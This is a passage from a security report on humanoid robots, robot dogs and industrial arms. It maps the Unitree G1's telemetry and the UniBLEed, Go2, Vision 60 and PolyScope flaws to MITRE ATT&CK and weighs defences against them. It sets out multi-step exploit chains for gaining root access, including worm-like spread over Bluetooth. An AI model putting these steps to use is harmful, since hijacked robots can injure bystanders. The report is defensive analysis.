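The volume of data is also evidence against continuous video. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server over the ten minutes, an average of about 2,500 bits per second. That is far too little for video and less than ordinary speech compression needs. The same passage also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to that server, which would be enough for a modest video stream but would have produced about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, roughly 400 times the reported total. The higher rate may be the momentary speed of a short burst, which Linux network tools can display for a connection.

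The 187,378 bytes could still include a short clip or a text transcript. The reports sent every 300 seconds account for at most about 14,000 of those bytes, and Mayoral-Vilches does not explain the rest. The total also excludes the conversation program's separate connection, which is the most likely route for anything a person says to the robot.

Other accounts go beyond what the capture shows. In the abstract of the long report, Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says only that the telemetry "could potentially include" them. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a threat-intelligence company's briefing for executives, uses "potentially" in the main text, but a picture caption presents the transmission of audio and video as fact. An ATT&CK mapping of the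 G1 based on that caption would include an event that nobody has documented.

Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest, since the long report ends by urging organisations to deploy defensive "Cybersecurity AIs", the kind of tool the company develops. That is a reason to discount some of the report's rhetoric, but not the captured messages, which Unitree's reply largely confirms.

### Unitree's reply

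Unitree responded on 29 September 2025. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and go online only if the customer sets up and authorises a connection. Once connected, a robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and "health status", to servers in Singapore or in the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation. It also promised better permission management and said it had completed most of its fixes for the reported flaws.

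Battery readings and joint temperatures reasonably count as health status, so the two sides largely agree on what the reports contain. They disagree about where the reports go, which Alias says is China. The robot's settings list one server name for China and another as the default, but these names don't show where the servers are.

Unitree and Alias also disagree about consent. Unitree treats connecting the robot to the internet as authorisation. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out. An owner who connects a G1 to install a security update has not obviously agreed to a status report every five minutes, so Alias has the stronger argument here, even if the reports are harmless.

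Alias Robotics wrote in a later post, *Insecure Humanoids*, that it had reviewed Unitree's updates and found only minor fixes, and that the periodic reports were still going to servers in China. The dispute was still open in September 2026, when Unitree showed the G1 at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair. No independent audit of the whole robot had resolved it, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

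### Five techniques, two matrices

On paper, five ATT&CK techniques resemble what the G1 does. All of them are in the Enterprise matrix and three also have Mobile versions.

**Audio Capture.** MITRE's Enterprise entry *Audio Capture* (2017) (T1123) describes an adversary who records through a computer's microphone or other devices to listen in on sensitive conversations. The G1's voice program does record, but as far as anyone has shown, it does so to answer the user. MITRE lists no mitigation. For Linux, it advises watching for programs that open the sound devices and then create files or start suspicious programs. Like the advice on cameras, this is weak for the G1 because its voice program keeps the microphones open all the time.

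Like its camera counterpart, the Mobile version, also titled *Audio Capture* (T1429; MITRE, 2017), depends on permission. Android 9 and later also restrict microphone access for apps in the background. The G1's voice program starts with the robot and runs in the background without asking for permission.

The Enterprise entry for **Video Capture** (T1125) again has no mitigation. MITRE's only mitigation in the Mobile entry (T1512) is to use a recent operating system, partly because iOS 14 and Android 12 introduced a green dot that appears while an app is using the camera. Mayoral-Vilches found no light or sound on the G1 to indicate recording, and only Unitree could add such an indicator.

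In **Automated Collection (T1119)**, an intruder uses scripts or similar means to gather data from inside a system. The status program also gathers readings automatically, but the listed mitigations, such as encrypting sensitive files, protect stored documents and don't stop a program that takes the readings itself.

**Scheduled Transfer (T1029).** An intruder sends stolen data out at set times or intervals, for instance to blend in with normal traffic. The G1's reports, sent every 300 seconds, match this closely, except that they are the robot's normal traffic.

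In MITRE's **Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041)**, an attacker steals data by sending it back over the command and control (C2) connection used to direct a hijacked machine. The G1's arrangement looks much the same from outside, because Unitree uses the same pair of servers for status reports, updates and commands. It is disputed whether this counts as theft. The ATT&CK list of Mobile techniques includes a version with nearly the same wording, T1646, but has no version of Automated Collection or Scheduled Transfer.

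The defences against T1041 do not suit the G1 either. One analytic in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2025) looks for unusual outbound traffic from programs that normally send none, but the G1's status program exists to send reports. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1041 Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* links the technique to data loss prevention, software on the device that classifies data and stops sensitive items from leaving. An owner has no ordinary way to install such software on a G1, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that properly securing the robot requires hacking it.

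All five techniques would fit directly if an intruder with root access copied the microphone and camera streams and sent them to their own server every five minutes. The programs, sensors and network connection could all be the same, so the grade depends on who receives the data.

### Can the manufacturer be the adversary?

ATT&CK's entries assume an adversary who had no right to be in the system, but Unitree built the G1 and wrote the software that sends the reports. Two techniques for reaching victims through their suppliers might still cover this reporting.

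In Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), an adversary tampers with a product or its delivery before the customer receives it, typically by hiding malicious code in another company's software update. This fits the G1 poorly, because nobody has suggested that anyone altered the robot after Unitree designed it. The mitigations fit poorly too. One is to keep software up to date, but on a G1 that means installing more software from the company under suspicion. Checking the software for tampering would not help, because Unitree meant to ship the status program as it is.

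MITRE has applied Supply Chain Compromise more loosely before. Its list of malicious software for the Mobile matrix includes Adups, which came pre-installed on some Android phones and sent users' text messages, contacts and locations to a server in China. MITRE maps Adups to that technique, so software that arrives with a new device can count. But Adups took the contents of private messages, and BLU, an American company that sold some of the phones, said it had not known about this. Unitree sells its own robot with its own software, and the captured reports describe the machine. The cases would be closely comparable if someone caught a G1 sending out audio from a room after Unitree had said it collects no private data without authorisation.

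Trusted Relationship (T1199) covers an adversary who breaches or exploits an organisation that already has access to the victim, such as an IT contractor. It would directly describe a criminal who broke into Unitree's servers and sent commands to customers' robots. Alias also raises the possibility that Chinese law could oblige Unitree to hand data to the government. Read literally, T1199 would cover a government that used this power, but Alias offers no evidence that this has happened to G1 data. Under ATT&CK's evidence rule, a legal power that nobody is known to have used does not count as a technique.

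The alternative is to treat the reports as a privacy and procurement matter. Unitree openly says that a connected robot may send them. Notice, consent and the location of the servers remain in dispute, and data-protection law and purchasing contracts routinely deal with these issues. Alias argues that the G1 breaches two articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Article 6 requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and Article 13 requires telling people about it. The Article 13 argument looks stronger, because consent is only one of several legal bases in Article 6. Both articles apply only to personal data, and a joint temperature is personal only when someone can link it to an identifiable owner, perhaps through the robot's serial number.

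The label also affects the response. A security team that logs the reports as exfiltration will look for an intruder who does not exist. A data-protection officer or purchasing department can instead write to Unitree and demand an answer.

An attacker can take over a channel that a maker built for itself, so privacy and security are hard to separate completely. Akalin and Giaretta (2026) make this argument in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* about a proposed EU law on detecting child abuse material, which they fear will push companies to build monitoring into care and telepresence robots. They call such monitoring a "de facto" backdoor. Their paper contains no data on the G1, but Mayoral-Vilches found a comparable weakness in that robot. Any user account on it could read the file containing the private key that the robot uses to identify itself to Unitree's servers. The team did not complete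 a login with the key.

On present evidence, the reports are a privacy and procurement matter, and the ATT&CK labels belong to whoever might hijack the same channels.

### Which defences an owner can use

For the G1, security researchers recommend filtering outbound traffic and separating networks. None of the 13 Mobile mitigations in MITRE ATT&CK covers either measure, so a defender has to take them from the Enterprise or ICS matrix, even though the robot's cameras and microphones make it seem more like a phone.

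Outbound filtering stops the reports. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a firewall rule that blocks a range of 65,536 internet addresses, including both known servers. The rule may also cut off unrelated services, and it stops working if Unitree moves its servers outside the range. More seriously, the owner will probably stop receiving security fixes, including any for the Bluetooth flaws that let a nearby attacker take over the robot. The update program connects to the same servers as the status program, and the encryption prevents an ordinary firewall from telling a battery reading from an update message. Opening the firewall occasionally would let updates through, but the reports would resume as well.

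The rule also has to cover every connection the robot has. One of the start-up scripts that Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed has a name that refers to SIM-card settings, so an owner should check whether the robot has a mobile connection, as the Hookii mower does. Such a connection would bypass the office firewall.

**Network segmentation** puts the robot on its own part of the office network, much like a separate home Wi-Fi network for gadgets. Updates and remote functions keep working, but the robot also keeps sending reports to the manufacturer. A phone that controls the robot locally may need to join the same network. According to IEEE Spectrum, Mayoral-Vilches similarly suggests using isolated Wi-Fi and switching off Bluetooth.

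An owner can combine segmentation with monitoring the volume of outgoing data. Recorded Future recommends watching for telemetry to foreign addresses. Encryption hides the content, but the captured traffic gives a rough baseline of 215,000 bytes in ten minutes to the two servers together. Continuous video would exceed that many times over and show up on a router's traffic counter, but a transcript or a few seconds of sound might not.

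Mayoral-Vilches says that keeping the robot offline is the only complete protection, but that it severely limits what the robot can do. Unitree describes offline use as the default, so a laboratory that wants a G1 only for walking experiments may lose little beyond over-the-air updates and probably cloud-based conversation.

Recorded Future advises buyers to ask what telemetry a robot collects, where that data goes and how the maker manages updates, and to count a vague answer against the purchase. G1 buyers could also ask Unitree to separate its update servers from its reporting servers, so that a firewall could block the reporting and still allow updates. The relevant mitigation in the ICS matrix is Supply Chain Management (M0817), which includes buying from trusted suppliers and testing what they deliver. Governments may make the decision for some buyers. According to Red Hot Cyber, a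 US House committee on competition with China wrote to the Secretary of Defense in May 2025, and by May 2026 some American politicians wanted the government to designate Unitree a supply-chain risk.

**Consent notices** address the complaint that nobody asked permission, but they do not change the data flow. A company can put up a sign and brief its staff before a G1 walks through the building. Only Unitree can add a consent request to the robot or its app that lets users refuse the reports and still receive updates. User Guidance, the closest mitigation in ATT&CK for Mobile, depends on users already having that choice.

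| Defence | Does it stop the reports? | Updates | Remote functions | Who can apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the servers | Yes, while the addresses stay the same | Probably lost | Those that use the blocked servers are lost | Owner with a suitable firewall |
| Separate network | No | Kept | Kept, if the phone can still reach the robot | Owner |
| Watch the volume of data | No, but it would reveal continuous video | Kept | Kept | Owner |
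| Keep the robot offline | Yes | Lost over the air | Lost over the internet | Owner |
| Purchasing rules | Only if the maker agrees or the buyer goes elsewhere | Kept | Kept | Buyer, before the purchase |
| Consent notice | No, unless people can refuse | Kept | Kept | Owner for a sign; maker for a choice on the robot |

The grades in the mapping below apply to what Unitree's own software does. If an intruder used the same sensors and connections, the first five rows would be graded "direct".

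| Step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the microphones open | Audio Capture (T1123, Enterprise; T1429, Mobile) | Strained | Enterprise: none. Mobile: Use Recent OS Version (M1006); User Guidance (M1011) | No; the robot asks for no permission |
| Keep the camera open | Video Capture (T1125, Enterprise; T1512, Mobile) | Strained | Enterprise: none. Mobile: Use Recent OS Version (M1006) | No; maker |
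| Gather readings from the battery, joints and programs | Automated Collection (T1119), Enterprise | Strained | Encrypt Sensitive Information (M1041), among others | No |
| Send a report every 300 seconds | Scheduled Transfer (T1029), Enterprise | Strained | Network Intrusion Prevention (M1031) | Only by blocking the servers, probably at the cost of updates |
| Send it to the servers that also handle commands | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041, Enterprise; T1646, Mobile) | Strained | Enterprise: Data Loss Prevention (M1057), among others. Mobile: none | No, short of breaking into the robot |
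| Ship the robot with the reporting software | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), Enterprise | Strained | Update Software (M1051), among others | Yes, but the updates come from the same maker |
| Reach robots through the maker's servers | Trusted Relationship (T1199), Enterprise | None for Unitree itself; direct for someone who breaks into its servers | Network Segmentation (M1030), among others | Yes |

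## Taking over Unitree robots by Bluetooth and the local network

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how someone near a Unitree G1 could take full control of it, including its cameras and motors. He called the attack UniBLEed, after Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), the low-power radio link that phones use to set up household gadgets.

UniPwn, an earlier attack, also took over the G1 this way. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it in September 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum, it gave an attacker root access to two Unitree robot dogs and two humanoids through the Bluetooth function that connects a robot to Wi-Fi. UniBLEed uses the same function.

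### Two routes to root access

Laflamme found two routes to root access on the G1's Locomotion PC, the onboard computer that runs its movement.

An attacker can exploit the first vulnerability, CVE-2026-76639, from the robot's own network, connecting by cable or through the robot's Wi-Fi access point (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). The attacker can plant a file through the upload function of the robot's chatbot and get another program to run it with root access (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). None of this requires a login.

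The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and takes five steps:

1. A device within range asks the robot for its key. The robot answers without pairing, but it sends the key in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service can decrypt it.
2. The attacker logs in to that service with a free Unitree account and submits the encrypted key. Until July 2026 the service decrypted it without checking whether the account owned the robot.
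3. With the key, the attacker can use the robot's Bluetooth setup functions as the owner would, and makes it join a Wi-Fi hotspot that the attacker runs.
4. A memory error in the setup program lets the attacker run commands with root access. To make this reliable, Laflamme first used the other flaw to learn where the program was in the robot's memory.
5. The hacked G1 repeats the attack on the next G1 in Bluetooth range.

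Step 2 relies on the same mistake as the DJI Romo flaw. Unitree's older robots had a cruder problem, credential flaws that affected the whole fleet. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, contrasts these flaws with Boston Dynamics' practice of giving each Spot robot dog its own cryptographic keys. By 2026 each G1 evidently had its own key too, but any customer could get any robot's key from the cloud service.

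### How far the attack reaches, and what Unitree has fixed

According to the Russian magazine Xakep, the flaws affect the G1 EDU with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots, but he tested robot-to-robot spread only between two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far a worm would spread in a warehouse with dozens of G1s. Unitree lists the G1 EDU as a separate model from the plain G1, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmation that the flaws affect other Unitree robots. Paganini's phrase "any G1 within Bluetooth range" therefore goes beyond what was tested.

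In July 2026 Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service. This broke the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, including the spread. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, so anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), describes an attack that needs no pairing or credentials. That was nearly true before July, when a free account was enough, but it overstates the risk now. (INCIBE is Spain's national cyber security agency.)

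The cloud fix did not address the faults in the robot itself. As of 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware release had fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this. Installing it is still the best option available to owners.

### Bluetooth and Wi-Fi as ways in

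ATT&CK's matrices treat radio differently. In Enterprise, MITRE's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) (T1669) covers attackers who get in by connecting to a wireless network, either an open one or one they have a valid login for. This describes someone who joins the G1's own access point, but it fits step 3 of the Bluetooth route less well, because there the robot joins the attacker's network.

One of the entry's examples, the Nearest Neighbor campaign, resembles the spread between robots. In that campaign, the Russian group APT28 got onto a target's Wi-Fi from a distance. MITRE describes the general method as hacking a computer with both wired and wireless connections in a nearby organisation and using it as a bridge. A hacked G1 could be the same kind of bridge, and it could also walk into range.

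Enterprise ATT&CK has no comparable entry for Bluetooth. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Other Network Medium* (2020) has a Bluetooth sub-technique (T1011.001), but it covers sending out stolen data. The changes MITRE highlights in v20 are in other areas, mainly AI and attacks on water utilities.

MITRE has retired the Mobile matrix technique that would have suited UniBLEed, Exploit via Radio Interfaces (T1477). Glexia's *T1477* preserves the definition, which covered messages sent over cellular, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or other radio links to exploit a flaw in the device's software. The nearest current entry is MITRE's *Exploitation for Initial Access* (T1664), whose examples include BlueBorne, a well-known set of Bluetooth flaws. Robot makers have a worse record of patching such bugs than makers of phone operating systems, who are typically very quick to do so according to Glexia's *T1664*, a copy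 of the definition.

The ICS matrix has the best match for the first radio contact. MITRE's *Wireless Compromise* (2020) (T0860) covers gaining unauthorised access by radio, possibly through a compromised wireless device. Its main example is a student in Łódź, Poland, who used a modified TV remote to change tram tracks and override the operators. A tram, like a robot, is a moving machine that can injure people, so this may be the closest precedent in ATT&CK for UniBLEed. The fit is still strained because the entry deals with access to an industrial radio network and lists plant workstations and field equipment as the targets.

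### Where the Enterprise matrix fits well

The natural label for the step that gives the attacker root access is MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* (2018) (T1210), in which an attacker already inside a network uses a programming error in another machine's software to run code there. MITRE lists Linux among the technique's platforms, and the G1's computer runs Linux. The technique fits both routes directly, since the attacker is on the robot's network in the first and the robot has joined the attacker's network in the second.

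The technique belongs to the tactic Lateral Movement, and its examples include the worms Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Each spread through office networks by exploiting a Windows flaw on one machine after another, much as a hacked G1 would attack its neighbour. But two G1s need not share a network, since they could belong to different companies at the same trade fair, or one could be offline. The phrase "once inside of a network" in MITRE's definition then fits only loosely, and separating networks, a defence MITRE lists, doesn't stop the attack because it spreads over Bluetooth.

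Some of MITRE's detection advice would also work on a G1. For Linux, MITRE suggests looking for a service that restarts soon after an incoming connection and then launches a command shell. Laflamme's first route restarts a service and then runs a command through it. For Wi-Fi, MITRE suggests watching the system's logs for connections to unfamiliar networks, which would catch a robot joining a stranger's hotspot. But the robot would have trouble sending a warning, because the attacker would already control its connection. An office would do better to have its own router raise an alarm when the robot disappears from the network.

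### When the hacked computer can walk

Xakep treats root access to the Locomotion PC as control of the whole robot, because that computer runs the camera, speaker and motors. Laflamme's list of what an attacker could do, quoted by Paganini, includes familiar attacks such as spying through the camera and replacing the onboard AI models. It also includes disabling collision detection, so that a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg) could run into a child, and walking the robot off the premises. A G1 costs around $20,000, so walking one away would be a substantial theft.

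An incident report about a mail server could use "T1210" and "root access" in the same way. The Enterprise matrix can describe what the attacker does to the computer, but its entries for damage cover effects like destroyed data, stopped services and forced restarts, some of which have different consequences on a robot. Restarting the computer that keeps a humanoid upright, for example, will probably make it fall over, perhaps onto someone. According to Sabouri, robot dogs correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a communication delay of just 50 milliseconds can make one miss a step on the stairs.

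A security team that finds a hacked laptop will usually disconnect it from the network or shut it down immediately. With a walking robot, someone has to clear the area or support the machine first, and ATT&CK's Enterprise mitigations don't include this step. The ICS matrix does cover physical damage and loss of safety, but industrial robot arms are a better test of that matrix.

Severity scores also leave out the danger to people nearby. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives the local-network flaw 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 and rates the attack as complex. VulnCheck's breakdown rates the effect on the robot's own system as high in every category and the effect on anything beyond it as "none", so the presence of a person in the robot's path does not raise the score.

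### Two robot dogs: the Go2 and the Vision 60

Laflamme and a colleague known as Ruikai had already found two flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, described in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026). CVE-2026-27509 let anyone who could reach the robot's DDS messages run programs on it with root access, without logging in. CVE-2026-27510 let an attacker reach the same faulty component by altering the ready-made action blocks that the Unitree app stores on the owner's phone. With either flaw, the attacker could tie the planted program to a button on the handheld controller, so that it would run again whenever the operator pressed that button.

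The first flaw again fits Exploitation of Remote Services directly. Laflamme and Ruikai found it on firmware 1.1.7 in October 2025. When Unitree asked them to try the attack on 1.1.11, it failed because the newer version suppressed the messages it relied on. That same day they found the route through the app. Unitree had blocked one way to reach the faulty component without repairing it. Unitree addressed the second flaw in version 1.1.13, in February 2026. Laflamme expects the first to remain in the EDU edition because of "the nature and requirements" of that product, presumably because its buyers want direct access to the robot's messages.

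The Vision 60, which Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, has simpler flaws that are less likely to be fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop (CVE-2026-12989). A modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing (CVE-2026-12990). An attacker on the local network could also cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control (CVE-2026-12991). INCIBE reported no fix for any of these flaws.

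Joining the Vision 60's Wi-Fi fits T1669 directly. Cutting off the operator can be mapped to Block Communications: Wi-Fi (T1695.003), a sub-technique MITRE added to the ICS matrix in 2026. MITRE's *Block Communications* (2026) includes an attacker who sits between two devices and drops their traffic, which is close to CVE-2026-12991. But the definition is about messages between office and plant systems, so applying it to a soldier's link to a robot dog is a stretch. A Vision 60 operator who loses the link also can't see where the robot is going.

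### How often robot makers fix published flaws

Three robots are too few to show whether slow or missing repairs are typical. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community published a database of known flaws in robots and drones, and in the AI software they use, on 2 December 2026. The group has ties to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and built the database with help from the security company VicOne. On CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, the group says it is interested in robots because a hacked one "does more than leak data".

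The Community's first analysis uses data up to 16 November 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, among all assessed records | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user, among robot records | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, among robot records | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
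| Possible serious effects on physical safety, among robot records | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Most of the 1,134 records are not specific to robots, so the first figure does not show that four in five robot flaws are open to remote attack. Of the 237 flaws that are not open to remote attack, only eight require someone to handle the machine. The rest probably need an attacker who can already run something on the system. The second figure is more informative about robots, and more worrying, because it covers attacks like Laflamme's first one on the Go2.

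For AI software, 90% of records had confirmed evidence of a fix. The gap of 40 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but the figures include only confirmed fixes. Unitree may have repaired UniBLEed, for example, without anyone outside the company verifying it, so the true share of repaired robot flaws is probably above half. Fixes to AI software are also easier to check, since much of it is open source and anyone can read the change. The figures count each flaw once, however many robots have it, so a flaw in a laboratory prototype weighs as much as one that affects a million robot vacuums.

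The safety figure is the least certain. The Community stresses that it is its own judgement and that nobody has shown attacks with these effects. VicOne also has a commercial interest, since the Tokyo-based company offers security services to car and robot makers, according to The Robot Report. It ran a hacking contest on physical safety with the Community at this year's DEF CON. Its commercial interest matters less for the count of fixes, which others can check against the public records.

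### Updates, separate networks and logins

MITRE's advice under Update Software (M1051), to patch computers and servers regularly, applies unchanged to robots, and following it is the best thing a G1 EDU owner can do. But on the Community's figures, the owner of a robot with a published flaw has only about an even chance of finding a confirmed fix. Vision 60 operators have no confirmed fix, and the Go2 EDU may never get one for its first flaw. Owners who block Unitree's servers to stop the G1's status reports will probably miss the updates too.

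According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the encryption that protects Unitree's firmware files depends on key material that an attacker can obtain, so an attacker could alter a file and a robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree product as of 26 February 2026. Nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered file into the update process, so the flaw is no reason to stop updating, but owners should take updates only from Unitree itself.

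**Network Segmentation (M1030)** protects the office from a hacked robot better than it protects the robot from people nearby. As with the vacuums, if the G1 is on a separate network, a hacked G1 cannot easily reach the laptops, and someone who hacks a laptop cannot easily exploit the G1's chatbot flaw. But a visitor can still connect to the robot's access point or contact it over Bluetooth, and UniBLEed then moves the robot to a different network.

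The ICS matrix has a more relevant measure, Minimize Wireless Signal Propagation (M0806), which uses weaker transmitters or shielding to keep the signal on the premises. An owner can get a similar effect by keeping visitors away from the robots or the robots away from each other, though robots that work together have to stay in range. Switching off Bluetooth would be simpler, and MITRE's general advice under T1210 is to disable unneeded services. However, G1 owners use Bluetooth to change the Wi-Fi settings, so they may occasionally need to turn it back on.

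The Community's figures most clearly support authentication as a defence, because 167 of the 255 robot flaws can be attacked without a login. It would have stopped an outsider from opening the Vision 60's administration page or using the Go2's messages. Only the maker can add it, though, and UniBLEed shows that a login is not enough. Under Wireless Compromise, MITRE tells defenders not to trust the radio link and to also check identity in the application (Communication Authenticity, M0802). Unitree had done roughly that for the G1's Wi-Fi setup, but the check failed because the company's cloud gave out the keys.

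Requiring someone to press a button on the robot before it accepts new Wi-Fi settings would be harder to get around. This resembles the second login factor that MITRE recommends for Wi-Fi networks, and it would have stopped Laflamme's attack at step 3 even with a valid key. It should also stop a worm, unless the hacked robot is a humanoid that can press the button on another robot.

| Attack step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
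|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the robot's own Wi-Fi (G1, Vision 60) | Wi-Fi Networks (T1669), Enterprise | Direct | Multi-factor Authentication (M1032), among others | No; maker |
| Get the encrypted key over Bluetooth (G1) | Wireless Compromise (T0860), ICS | Strained | Minimize Wireless Signal Propagation (M0806), among others | Partly, by keeping strangers out of range |
| Have Unitree's cloud decrypt the key (G1) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), Enterprise | Direct | Update Software (M1051), among others | No; maker |
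| Make the robot join the attacker's hotspot (G1) | Wi-Fi Networks (T1669), Enterprise | Strained | Network Segmentation (M1030), among others | Yes, but the robot leaves the separate network |
| Gain root access (G1, Go2) | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), Enterprise | Direct | Update Software (M1051), among others | Yes, where the maker has released a fix |
| Take over a second robot (G1) | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), Enterprise | Strained | Network Segmentation (M1030), among others | Yes, but it does not block Bluetooth |
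| Walk the robot away (G1) | Unauthorized Message: Command Message (T1692.001), ICS | Strained | Communication Authenticity (M0802), among others | No; and an attacker with root access could probably sign the messages too |

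## Industrial robot arms: the matrix for industrial control systems

Factory arms are the robots closest to the equipment that MITRE wrote the ICS matrix for, such as power plants, oil refineries and transport systems. When MITRE (2020) released the matrix, it listed serious harm to human life among the possible effects of attacks on such systems.

### Tactics and impacts for physical machines

MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018) lists four techniques for disrupting a machine's work: repeatedly changing a controller's input and output values, replacing firmware, changing settings, and sending unauthorised messages. Inhibit Response Function covers attacks on safeguards, which according to MITRE ATT&CK include safety and protection functions and the operator's ability to step in. Raising an arm's speed would fall under Impair Process Control, while disabling its light curtain (a row of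 beams that stops the arm when a person steps through) would fall under Inhibit Response Function. An attacker who wanted to hurt someone might need both tactics.

The Enterprise and ICS matrices each have a tactic called Impact, but only the ICS version covers physical damage. MITRE's *Damage to Property* (2020), technique T0879, includes an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, that led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace. MITRE ATT&CK defines Loss of Safety (T0880) as compromising the functions that keep a process safe when dangerous conditions occur. Its one example is Triton, malware that could reprogram a plant's safety system to let unsafe conditions persist.

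None of the matrix's 12 Impact techniques is specifically for injury to a person. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) (T0831) reports that the Łódź tram attack derailed four trams and injured twelve people, and uses it as an example of tampering with a physical process. The attack is also listed under Damage to Property. If a hacked arm hit a worker, an analyst would have to choose between the same labels, which could also apply if the arm hit a stack of pallets.

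### The nearest thing to a robot in the asset list

The ICS matrix has 18 types of equipment, which MITRE calls assets. MITRE made only minor corrections to them in v20, and the full list, which Glexia reproduces, still includes no robot or robot controller.

The closest match to a robot controller is the programmable automation controller, a more capable relative of the small industrial computers (PLCs) that run pumps and conveyor belts. MITRE's *Programmable Automation Controller (PAC)* (2025) describes it as often having advanced features for motion control, drive control and vision, which cover much of what a robot controller does. The techniques listed for it include exploiting remote services, modifying parameters and sending unauthorised commands, so a plant engineer could reasonably use them as a checklist for an arm. The match is imperfect because MITRE lists the device only as an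 embedded platform, and some arms run on ordinary Linux computers.

MITRE could close this gap without creating a new asset. Version 18 introduced a "related assets" field that, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects*, links the names different sectors use for similar equipment. The automation controller's entry has two related names, neither of which refers to a robot. Adding "robot controller" would help people find the right techniques, and the rule requiring evidence of real attacks applies to techniques, not to equipment names.

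### The PolyScope 5 flaw

Universal Robots makes collaborative arms, or cobots, which can work next to people without a fence. *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory the company published on 11 May, describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the arms. The flaw is in the Dashboard Server, a network service through which other computers can load, start and stop an arm's programs. The service passed incoming text to the operating system without neutralising special characters that could be read as part of a command. An attacker could therefore add an operating-system command to a request without logging in. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

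The attack works only if the Dashboard Server is switched on and the attacker can reach its port. Universal Robots says its arms are not designed to be reachable from the internet and that company firewalls typically block such access. The attacker would therefore normally start inside the company's network, perhaps on an infected office computer or a technician's laptop.

Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, thinks that first foothold may not be hard to get. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens explains that customers may use the Ethernet port on the arm's control box to report to a central management unit, control the arm remotely or operate other equipment. The networks involved are often flat, so any machine on them can reach any other. The control box is a general-purpose Linux computer connected to other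 machines. Mens describes the least severe outcome as complete control of one cobot, with possible danger to people, and the worst as control of a whole fleet and its attached equipment.

Version 5.25.1 of PolyScope 5 fixes the flaw. For plants that cannot update immediately, Universal Robots recommends putting the arm behind a firewall, separate from the business network, switching off the Dashboard Server if no application uses it, and allowing connections only from trusted computers. A plant engineer can do all three using the arm's settings and the plant's own network equipment, while owners of the Shark vacuums and the G1 had no comparable options.

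Sources disagree on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of exploitation when the advisories came out. OffSeq (2026), a threat-tracking service, still had no evidence of attacks or of public attack code at the end of October. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911* (2026), an entry in a Russian security company's database, lists exploitation as "confirmed". That claim is probably a mistake, because it dates from May at the latest and CISA had still not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities five months later. However, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for a web server, since few plants are likely to check an arm's control box for intruders.

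### Earlier attacks on robot arms

*Breaking The Laws Of Robotics* (Quarta et al., 2017) had shown years earlier that an attacker could do more to an arm than stop it. The team, from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, demonstrated attacks on standard industrial robots. They altered the settings that govern how the controller corrects the arm's movements, and the calibration values it uses to locate the arm's joints. The operator's program stayed the same, but the arm carried it out inaccurately. This sabotage is more subtle than a crash because the error can be too small for an operator to notice and still large enough to spoil a part.

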